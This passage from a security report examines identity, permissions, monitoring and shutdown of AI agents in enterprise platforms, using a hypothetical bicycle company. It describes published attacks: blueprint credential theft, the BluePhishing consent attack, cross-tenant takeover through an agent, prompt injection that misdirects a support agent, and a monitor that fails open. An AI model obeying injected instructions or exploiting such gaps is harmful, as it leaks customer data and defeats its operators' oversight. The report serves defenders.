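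Semperis found similar gaps for agent users. According to Microsoft's documentation, agent users can't hold privileged administrator roles, but Semperis was able to assign them 3 of the 32 roles that Microsoft marks as privileged. Two of these give broad read access, and the third, AI Administrator, lets its holder manage agents. Semperis could also make an agent user an Exchange Administrator, a role that Microsoft doesn't mark as privileged although it lets its holder manage the company's mail system.

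Semperis attributes such gaps to how Microsoft built the system. An agent user is a type of ordinary user account, so every part of Entra that handles users has to recognise agents and apply the extra restrictions. Any part that fails to do so treats the agent as a person. Compass did its work in about two weeks and warns that Microsoft is still changing the product, so these results may soon be out of date.

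### One blueprint and ten agents

Datadog found in June 2026 that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can act as every agent identity created from it, in every tenant. The original credential keeps working, so the agents' owner may not notice anything.

Suppose the bicycle company has ten agents, and each blueprint has one credential with a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. The company could create all ten agents from one blueprint, five from each of two blueprints, or each agent from its own blueprint. The table assumes that the thefts are independent.

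| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Agents the thief reaches with one credential |
|---|---|---|
| Ten blueprints | 9.6% | 1 |
| Two blueprints | 2.0% | 5 |
| One blueprint | 1.0% | 10 |

On average, the company loses control of 0.1 agents a year under each arrangement. With one blueprint, thefts are rarer but far more serious.

The average also leaves out what the agents can do together. Suppose one of the ten can read every order but can't send mail, and another can send mail but can't read orders. A thief who wanted to email the customer list from the company's own address would need both. With ten blueprints, the chance that both credentials are stolen in the same year is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. With a single blueprint it is one in 100, because one stolen credential gives the thief both permissions, which the separate identities were supposed to keep apart.

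Disabling one agent wouldn't help much, since the thief could switch to another. Every blueprint principal can also create new agents, and Microsoft allows up to 250 per blueprint in each tenant.

The calculations overstate the benefit of using ten blueprints if the company keeps all ten credentials in the same place, or if it would protect a single credential more carefully than it protects ten. They also leave out people who can add a credential to a blueprint instead of stealing one. In Compass's tests, these included the blueprint's owner and anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role. Splitting the agents across blueprints wouldn't protect them from a thief who had taken over one of those administrators' accounts, because those administrators can change any blueprint in the tenant.

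Ownership needs particular care because an owner can gain permissions that nobody meant to give them. Compass demonstrated this with a blueprint whose agent could assign administrative roles. It treated the owner's account as compromised and was able to make that account a Global Administrator. Sponsors are safer. Compass found that they could add other sponsors but had no other technical control over an agent. Microsoft also gave its older Application Administrator role, which has been used to take over ordinary applications, no control over the new system.

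### Blueprints that cross between organisations

A company can use a blueprint that another organisation publishes. The publisher keeps the credentials, and the agents live in the customer's tenant.

Datadog Security Labs staged an attack on a parent company and its subsidiary, which had separate tenants. The attacker started with an Agent ID Administrator's account at the parent and found a blueprint for personnel agents. The blueprint had no agents at the parent, so a reviewer there might have considered it harmless. But the subsidiary had used it to create an agent that issued temporary passes to employees who were locked out of their accounts. The attacker used that agent to get a pass for a Global Administrator. The pass replaced both the password and multi-factor authentication, and the attacker used it to take control of the subsidiary's tenant.

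In the demonstration, the subsidiary's security depended on an account it couldn't see. The attack required a compromised administrator and an agent with a very powerful permission, so the demonstration doesn't show that such attacks are easy. Datadog compares the risk to the Midnight Blizzard intrusion, in which attackers used an application registered in one tenant to gain privileged access to another.

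The same would apply to a software vendor. If 200 customers each ran ten agents from its blueprint, one credential would open all 2,000, whereas the Drift intruder had to copy each customer's token. Customers would have little chance of noticing beforehand because, as Datadog Security Labs explains, they can't list or remove the credentials of someone else's blueprint. Their sign-in logs show what type of credential the blueprint has used, but not one that an attacker has added and not yet tried. Datadog suggests asking whether the vendor's blueprint can be recreated in the customer's own tenant, which would give the customer control of the credential.

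### BluePhishing: approving an attacker's blueprint

An attacker may not need to compromise a trusted vendor if an employee will approve the attacker's own blueprint. Proofpoint, which sells email and cloud security, describes this attack in *BluePhishing* (2026). It argues that Agent ID closely follows Microsoft's older model for applications and can be abused in many of the same ways.

*250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian security news site SecurityLab, gives the fullest press account of the attack. The attacker prepares a blueprint in their own tenant and sends the target a link to Microsoft's genuine consent screen, as in CoPhish. An administrator who accepts can approve permissions for the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee can pass on only their own existing access.

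The approval creates a blueprint principal in the target's tenant. Microsoft automatically gives this principal the right to create agent identities, and the target can't withdraw that right separately. The attacker, who holds the blueprint's credential, can then create an agent in that tenant and obtain tokens for it without anyone's password. The agent inherits whatever permissions the target approved.

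Proofpoint demonstrated the attack in tests, using the new agent to read information about the company's users and groups, but had no evidence of anyone using the method in a real attack. Press coverage is inconsistent on this. According to the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, criminals are already using the method, while eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) presents it as a demonstration by researchers.

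The 250 agents in Antipov's headline are Microsoft's limit for one blueprint in one tenant, not the number of agents in a known attack. Controlling more than one would give an attacker little extra access, since agents of the same blueprint inherit the same permissions. The extra agents would mainly help the attacker keep that access. If the company found and disabled one, the attacker could use another or create a replacement, so the company would have to deal with the blueprint principal itself.

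Every new agent must have a sponsor, but this does little to stop an attacker. Compass, which had demonstrated a similar attack in June, needed only the username of somebody at the target company to meet this requirement. An attacker could apparently name Owen as the sponsor of an agent Owen had never heard of, so investigators shouldn't treat the name in the sponsor field as proof that the person agreed.

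Compass's demonstration was more alarming than Proofpoint's in that the administrator approved one of the six dangerous permissions, which let the new agent add credentials to the company's existing applications. But the consent screens showed that permission, so an administrator who read them could have refused. Proofpoint's target approved much less, and a request to read the staff directory looks reasonable for an office assistant.

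Proofpoint warned Microsoft before publishing the study. Neither Antipov's report nor Compass's article quotes a reply from Microsoft. Microsoft seems to have accepted some of the underlying concerns, since it blocks certain permissions for agents and, according to Datadog, advises against protecting privileged blueprints with simple secrets.

Microsoft is loosening its rules in another respect. Antipov describes a Microsoft notice, MC1506733, of a plan to let ordinary Entra users create blueprints by default from November 2026. This may keep some agents off personal accounts, but if employees own the blueprints they create, many more accounts could be used to take over an agent. Someone who steals an employee's password might then get into the agents that employee built as well as the employee's files.

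### Authority that passes through several agents

Entra can identify one agent acting in one tenant. But companies also want agents to delegate work to each other, and there is no common standard yet for recording how authority passed from the person who started the task to the last agent.

Suppose a customer reports a broken wheel. The support agent passes the complaint to a returns agent, which asks an agent at the courier company to collect the parcel and file a damage claim. The courier's system receives a valid token from the returns agent. Later, the courier wants to know whether the claim was authorised by the customer, Ruth, or one of the agents acting alone.

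Otsuka and colleagues explain that authority should narrow at each step. If the support agent may approve refunds of up to $20, it shouldn't be able to pass on authority to approve $50. Companies can't enforce this today, partly because services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. The courier might call its permission "file claims", and a program can't tell whether that is narrower or wider than "refund up to $20".

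The logs have a similar problem, because no standard ensures that the two companies' records use the same format or can be matched to each other. Even within one company, visibility is often poor. In a 2026 Gravitee survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility of communication between agents.

The most developed proposal comes from Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Its authors work for companies including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's AWS. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs credentials of its own, and apply existing standards to it. Several of their requirements would fix weaknesses in the bicycle company's arrangements:

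- Each agent has exactly one identifier, with short-lived credentials that are cryptographically tied to it. The draft rejects permanent API keys for this purpose.
- The language model never has access to the credentials, so a malicious email can't persuade it to reveal them.
- A click on "Approve" in the agent's own window isn't enough to authorise an action. The sign-in service has to issue a grant that reflects it.
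- The log records the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, and an identifier that links related requests.

The last item is close to the record that would have revealed the support agent's hundred lookups for one email. The linking identifier could also connect the courier's entry to the customer's complaint, if both companies kept the same identifier.

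But the draft doesn't define a new protocol or a common format for these records. It recommends but doesn't require that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task. It also leaves out how to translate a task written in ordinary language into permissions, which is the hard part of deciding what the support agent needs.

IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by a co-author of the draft, defends this approach: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." It argues that the pieces already work at large scale and that newcomers waste effort by reinventing them. Otsuka and colleagues consider the gaps too deep for more engineering alone to close. The assembly argument is stronger for a single agent inside one company, where short-lived credentials and tokens that name both user and agent would be a great improvement on a shared key. On the courier's question, Otsuka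 and colleagues are closer to the truth, because assembling today's standards wouldn't give the two companies a shared way to compare "file claims" with a refund limit.

In their April survey, they noted that the draft's security section still read "TODO". By the July version the section had text, although most of it refers readers to the security advice in other standards. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft, and by September a successor had replaced the version by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption means that the group will develop the proposal, so companies cannot yet rely on it as a finished standard.

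### What a valid identity can't show

A separate identity doesn't prevent prompt injection, because an agent misdirected by an injected prompt still has a genuine token. It doesn't always distinguish between copies of an agent either. Otsuka and colleagues point out that somebody could run hundreds of instances with one credential, unless the system ties that credential to a particular machine.

For the bicycle company, moving its agents from Ruth's account to identities of their own would have uneven effects.

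| Problem | Effect of a separate identity |
|---|---|
| The log blames Ruth or Owen for what an agent did | Solved, if the file store also records whom the agent was serving |
| Ruth leaves, and her agents depend on her account | Mostly solved, but somebody must take over as sponsor |
| An agent misbehaves and the company wants to stop it | Easier, because disabling it doesn't affect any person |
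| A thief obtains the blueprint's credential | Worse than before if many agents share the blueprint |
| The support agent can read all 20,000 customers' records | Unchanged until somebody narrows its permissions |
| A stranger's email misdirects the support agent | Unchanged, though the log names the right agent |

Companies are probably most likely to fool themselves about the fifth row. A new identity starts with few permissions, and if that stalls the agent, the easiest fix is to give it every permission Ruth's account had. The agent would then appear in the log under its own name but could still open her notes on staff performance.

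## How should an organisation set up, watch and stop an agent?

Suppose the bicycle company gives its support agent its own identity and, this time, doesn't copy Ruth's permissions to it. The IT department must then choose eight settings. The table compares the agent Ruth first built with one the company could reasonably defend after an incident.

| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Ruth's | An agent identity with its own mailbox |
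| Readable data | All support mail and all 20,000 customers' records | The last 30 days of support mail, and the orders of the customer who wrote in |
| Permitted actions | Send mail, change orders, issue refunds | Send replies, ask staff to issue a refund |
| Recipients | Any address | The email address on the customer's order |
| Approval | None for replies | None for routine replies; staff approve refunds and unusual replies |
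| Logging | Separate logs in Ruth's name | Agent, customer and originating email for each action, with an alert above three orders per email |
| Owner | Nobody formally | Ruth, as sponsor |
| Expiry date | None | 90 days, unless renewed |

The separate account keeps Ruth's name out of the log, but she can no longer build an agent in an afternoon, because the IT department has to create the account first.

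If the agent can read less data, a malicious email can expose one customer's orders and a month of support mail, but not the whole customer list. However, the agent then can't help someone who asks about a present that a relative ordered, or look up a complaint from last spring. The order system has to enforce the limit on order data, because OpenAI's action constraints restrict what an agent may ask an app to do and don't filter what the app returns. For example, a builder could stop an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but another permitted search could still return a message containing it.

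An agent that can't issue refunds can't pay an angry customer on its own, but a customer who writes on Friday evening may have to wait until Monday for the money. The list of actions also needs watching, since OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a connector that now only reads. According to OpenAI's help page on administrator controls, *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, ChatGPT administrators can keep an app's new actions off, although some apps don't support this.

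Microsoft recommends restricting recipients to approved domains or fixed addresses. Customers' addresses can be at any domain, so the company's mail server has to check that each reply is going to the address on the order. This is safer than replying to whoever wrote, because a stranger can forge a customer's address and have replies sent elsewhere. With this check, the real customer would get the answer. Anyone who writes from a different address than the one they ordered with has to wait for a member of staff.

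Approval catches some of what the other limits miss and takes a few minutes of staff time each day. The fuller log lets an investigator trace a leak to the email that caused it. OpenAI advises companies to minimise sensitive content in such records, because storing prompts and messages can create privacy obligations. Investigators may therefore have to fetch the original email from the mailbox.

The last two settings deal with forgotten agents. If Ruth leaves, Entra automatically makes her manager the sponsor, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. The agent therefore still has a sponsor, but the manager may not know what it does. Extending the 90 days requires new approval, and if Ruth misses the notice while on holiday, customers stop getting replies.

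### Who is responsible for what

In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI divides responsibility by who runs the agent. The vendor may run it, as with ChatGPT workspace agents, or the customer may run it on its own servers and buy only access to a model.

| Task | Vendor runs the agent | Customer runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the servers and the harness | Mostly the vendor | Customer |
| Keeping customers' data apart | Mostly the vendor | Vendor for the model service, customer for the rest |
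| Protecting stored credentials | Vendor, if its platform holds them | Customer |
| Deciding who may use the agent and what it may reach | Customer | Customer |
| Deciding what needs approval | Customer | Customer |
| Answering for the outcome | Customer | Customer |

The same logic applies to mixed arrangements. If the bicycle company let a ChatGPT agent reach the order system through a gateway on the company's own network, the company would still be responsible for the gateway.

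Under this division, both sides share responsibility for the Vercel breach. Context.ai had to protect the tokens it stored, and Vercel had to limit what an employee could grant. The last row of the table is more debatable. OpenAI sells an agent platform, so it has an interest in saying that the organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. The principle is fair when a customer gives an agent too much access, but less fair when the platform itself fails, because the customer can't inspect the vendor's servers and has to rely on whatever evidence the vendor provides. OpenAI does advise customers to find out what that evidence is, which is best done before signing the contract.

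### Who should bear the risk of unsafe defaults?

Vendors can argue that they already start customers in a safe position. Microsoft says Copilot Studio directs builders towards requiring sign-in. If they choose not to require it, it warns them while they design the agent and again when they publish it. Administrators can also forbid agents that don't require sign-in. On this view, someone who ignores two warnings has accepted the risk. Vendors also have a practical argument against very strict settings. OpenAI points out that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight.

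The research on ServiceNow and Copilot Studio supports the opposite view. AppOmni found that customers often didn't realise their agents had joined the same team, and Zenity found that Copilot Studio opened each new agent to others without notifying its builder. Nobody in those cases had ignored a warning, and customers couldn't make decisions about settings they didn't know existed.

Defaults can also be least protective for the customers with the least help. OpenAI turns connected apps off by default for Enterprise and Edu customers but on for Business customers. The bicycle company would probably buy the Business plan, and it has nobody whose job is to review apps. OpenAI may have reasoned that a small firm has no administrator to switch each app on. Employees still have to authorise their own accounts, which limits the exposure.

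A default can be unsafe because of what it allows when a safeguard fails. Copilot Studio can send an agent's planned actions to an outside monitoring system, which has one second to object. Microsoft says that if no answer arrives in time, the agent assumes approval. This keeps a slow monitor from stalling every agent in the company, but if the monitor crashes, every action goes ahead unchecked. For refunds, the bicycle company would be better off with a delay than with no check.

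Customers cannot remove every risk through configuration. The security company Silverfort found that Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role, meant only for managing agents, let its holders take ownership of ordinary applications' accounts. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) explains that an attacker with the role could add a password to such an account, act as the application and perhaps gain control of the whole tenant. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April. Before the fix, even a customer who had given the role to only one trusted employee would have been exposed if someone had stolen that employee's account.

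It seems fairest for vendors to bear the risk of default settings that expose customers, and for customers to bear the risk when they turn off a protection after a clear warning. Vendors would then bear the risk of Connected Agents and ServiceNow's automatic teams, and the company would bear the risk of Ruth's decision to drop approval for replies.

### Watching for changes to the agent

The alert on orders covers what the agent does, but the company also needs to notice when somebody changes the agent itself. Datadog Security Labs recommends an alert for any new credential on a blueprint, because whoever adds one can act as any of the blueprint's agents. Entra records this as the same event as adding a credential to an ordinary application, so the alert will also go off when a developer renews an application's certificate.

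Other agent events also have generic labels. When someone creates an agent identity, the log records that a service principal was added, which is Microsoft's general term for an application's account in a tenant. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* tells investigators to check the "agentType" field to distinguish agent identities from other service principals.

Companies shouldn't count on Microsoft to spot a compromised agent. Microsoft has announced a feature to flag risky agents, much as it flags risky sign-ins by people, but in July 2026 Datadog Security Labs quoted Microsoft's documentation as saying that all these detections were offline.

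### Stopping a compromised agent

Suppose the alert goes off because the support agent has tried to look up a hundred orders for one email. The company could respond in this order.

1. Halt new runs. ChatGPT administrators can suspend an agent, and Copilot Studio administrators can quarantine one, which leaves it visible but unusable. Someone should then try to use it. Microsoft warns that for its older "classic" chatbots, the quarantine command reports success while the chatbot stays available. Suspending is better than deleting, because OpenAI can't restore a deleted agent.
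2. End active runs. Work that began before the suspension may continue, and runs that another program requested may still be waiting in a queue. OpenAI notes that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way, so this needs its own command.
3. Revoke access at each connected app. Datadog Security Labs explains how to disable the agent's identity in Entra's admin centre, which stops it from getting new tokens there. The company still has to close the agent's account in the order system, and revoke any grant in an application that doesn't rely on Entra.
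4. Disable linked agents and triggers. These include schedules, Slack channels, agents that can call this one, and the separate access tokens that let other programs start it. If a thief may have the blueprint's credential, the company should disable the blueprint as well.
5. Preserve the logs. Staff should export them before deleting anything, then search again the next day, because Microsoft says some audit entries take up to 24 hours to appear. If nobody had turned auditing on, there will be nothing to search.
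6. Check for changes left behind, such as new credentials, accounts or mail rules.

This order suits cases where an email has misdirected the agent. If a thief has copied the agent's token, as in the Drift case, the third step should come first, because the thief can use the token even when the agent isn't running.

When the company can't tell which agents are involved, it can stop them all. Microsoft's access policies can refuse tokens to every agent identity in a tenant, including new ones, without changing the agents themselves. This requires a paid licence, and Microsoft advises trying the policies in a mode that only reports what they would block. The company should run this trial in advance, because it won't have time during an attack. A policy for agent identities doesn't cover agents from earlier versions of Copilot Studio, which may run on ordinary application accounts.

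### Why access can survive

Most of the obvious steps leave something working.

| What the company does | What may still work |
|---|---|
| Suspends the agent on its platform | Tokens that another service already holds |
| Disables the agent's identity in Entra | Access tokens from the past hour, and sessions that an app manages itself |
| Resets Ruth's Microsoft password | A malicious outside app that she approved |
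| Changes Ruth's Google password | Apps that can open her files, calendar or contacts but not her mail |
| Deletes a malicious app from Entra | The same app, if another employee approves it later |

The hour in the second row is the default lifetime of Microsoft's access tokens, which administrators can't revoke, according to CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025). Microsoft says that applications supporting continuous access evaluation can reject a token almost as soon as an administrator revokes access. Unless the company knows that an app supports this, it should plan for the full hour. Blocking the agent's account inside the order system is quicker, because the system can then refuse a token that is still valid.

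Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* says that resetting passwords and requiring multi-factor authentication aren't effective against a malicious app that an employee has approved. Microsoft recommends disabling the app instead of deleting it, because a disabled app can't get new tokens and nobody else can approve it.

If both of Ruth's agents ran on her Google account, changing her password would cut off the support agent but not the file agent, because apps keep their access to Drive, calendars and contacts after the change, according to Notebookcheck. According to Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016), an app that can read both mail and files loses all its access, though apps from Google's business marketplace were exempt from this revocation. Someone who changed a password and saw one agent stop might wrongly conclude that both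 had.

The search for leftover changes should cover anything that could let the attacker back in. ThaiCERT advises checking for new owners and new secrets on privileged accounts. Microsoft lists mail forwarding rules among the things a malicious app can reach, and such a rule could keep sending customers' messages to a stranger long after the app is removed. Datadog Security Labs found that an agent identity could hold permission to change any employee's sign-in methods. If the compromised agent had that permission, the company would have to check every employee's account.

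Staff should also compare the agent's instructions with an earlier version. ChatGPT keeps earlier versions and can republish them. In Microsoft Entra, deleting a blueprint can make the log harder to interpret, because Entra may remove the blueprint's agents hours or days later. Microsoft says the log lists these removals under an application called "Delete Agent Identities Task" with no identifier, which looks suspicious but is normal.

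None of these steps can recall an email that the agent has already sent. If the agent has sent out customers' addresses, the company has to work out which customers are affected and tell them. OpenAI recommends rehearsing an incident, including an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before giving an agent broad freedom. The bicycle company could do this in an afternoon by planting a test email, running through the six steps and timing how long the order system keeps accepting the agent's requests.

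### What OWASP and NIST ask for

In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks with suggested remedies for each. OWASP (2025) puts the hijacking of an agent's goals first, with EchoLeak as the example, followed by the misuse of tools and the abuse of identity and privilege. To prevent abuse of identity and privilege, a summary by the security company Aikido lists short-lived credentials, permissions for a single task, a separate identity for each agent, and a check on every action. The revised support agent has a separate identity but meets the other three only in part, since its permissions last 90 days and cover every customer email, not one task.

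NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST took comments on the proposal until April. ExecutiveGov reports that the standards under consideration include OAuth, and that the topics include audit records and prompt injection. The proposal doesn't yet specify which settings Ruth's company should choose.

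NIST's other project would be more specific. It is adapting SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to different kinds of AI, with one version for single agents and another for groups of agents. In October 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed use cases, and the only draft text offered for discussion was an outline for predictive AI. The project isn't limited to very advanced systems; its title follows a September 2026 executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

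The bicycle company does not have to follow OWASP's list, which OWASP has no power to enforce, or NIST's adapted controls, which NIST describes as guidelines. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, so the finished versions of the adapted controls may affect them first. Contracts could also affect private companies. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work on agents may lead to guidance that influences procurement requirements, and a large customer could already require OWASP's remedies in a purchase agreement. Data-protection law may separately require the bicycle company to keep its customers' addresses safe.

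Neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's list of common mistakes gives figures on whether companies that follow the advice have fewer incidents. The evidence for these controls comes from tests, such as Progent's on AgentDojo, and from tracing how a particular limit would have interrupted a known attack. That is good reason to expect a mail server that rejects unapproved recipients to prevent leaks by email to those recipients, but it doesn't show how many breaches a year the whole set of controls prevents.
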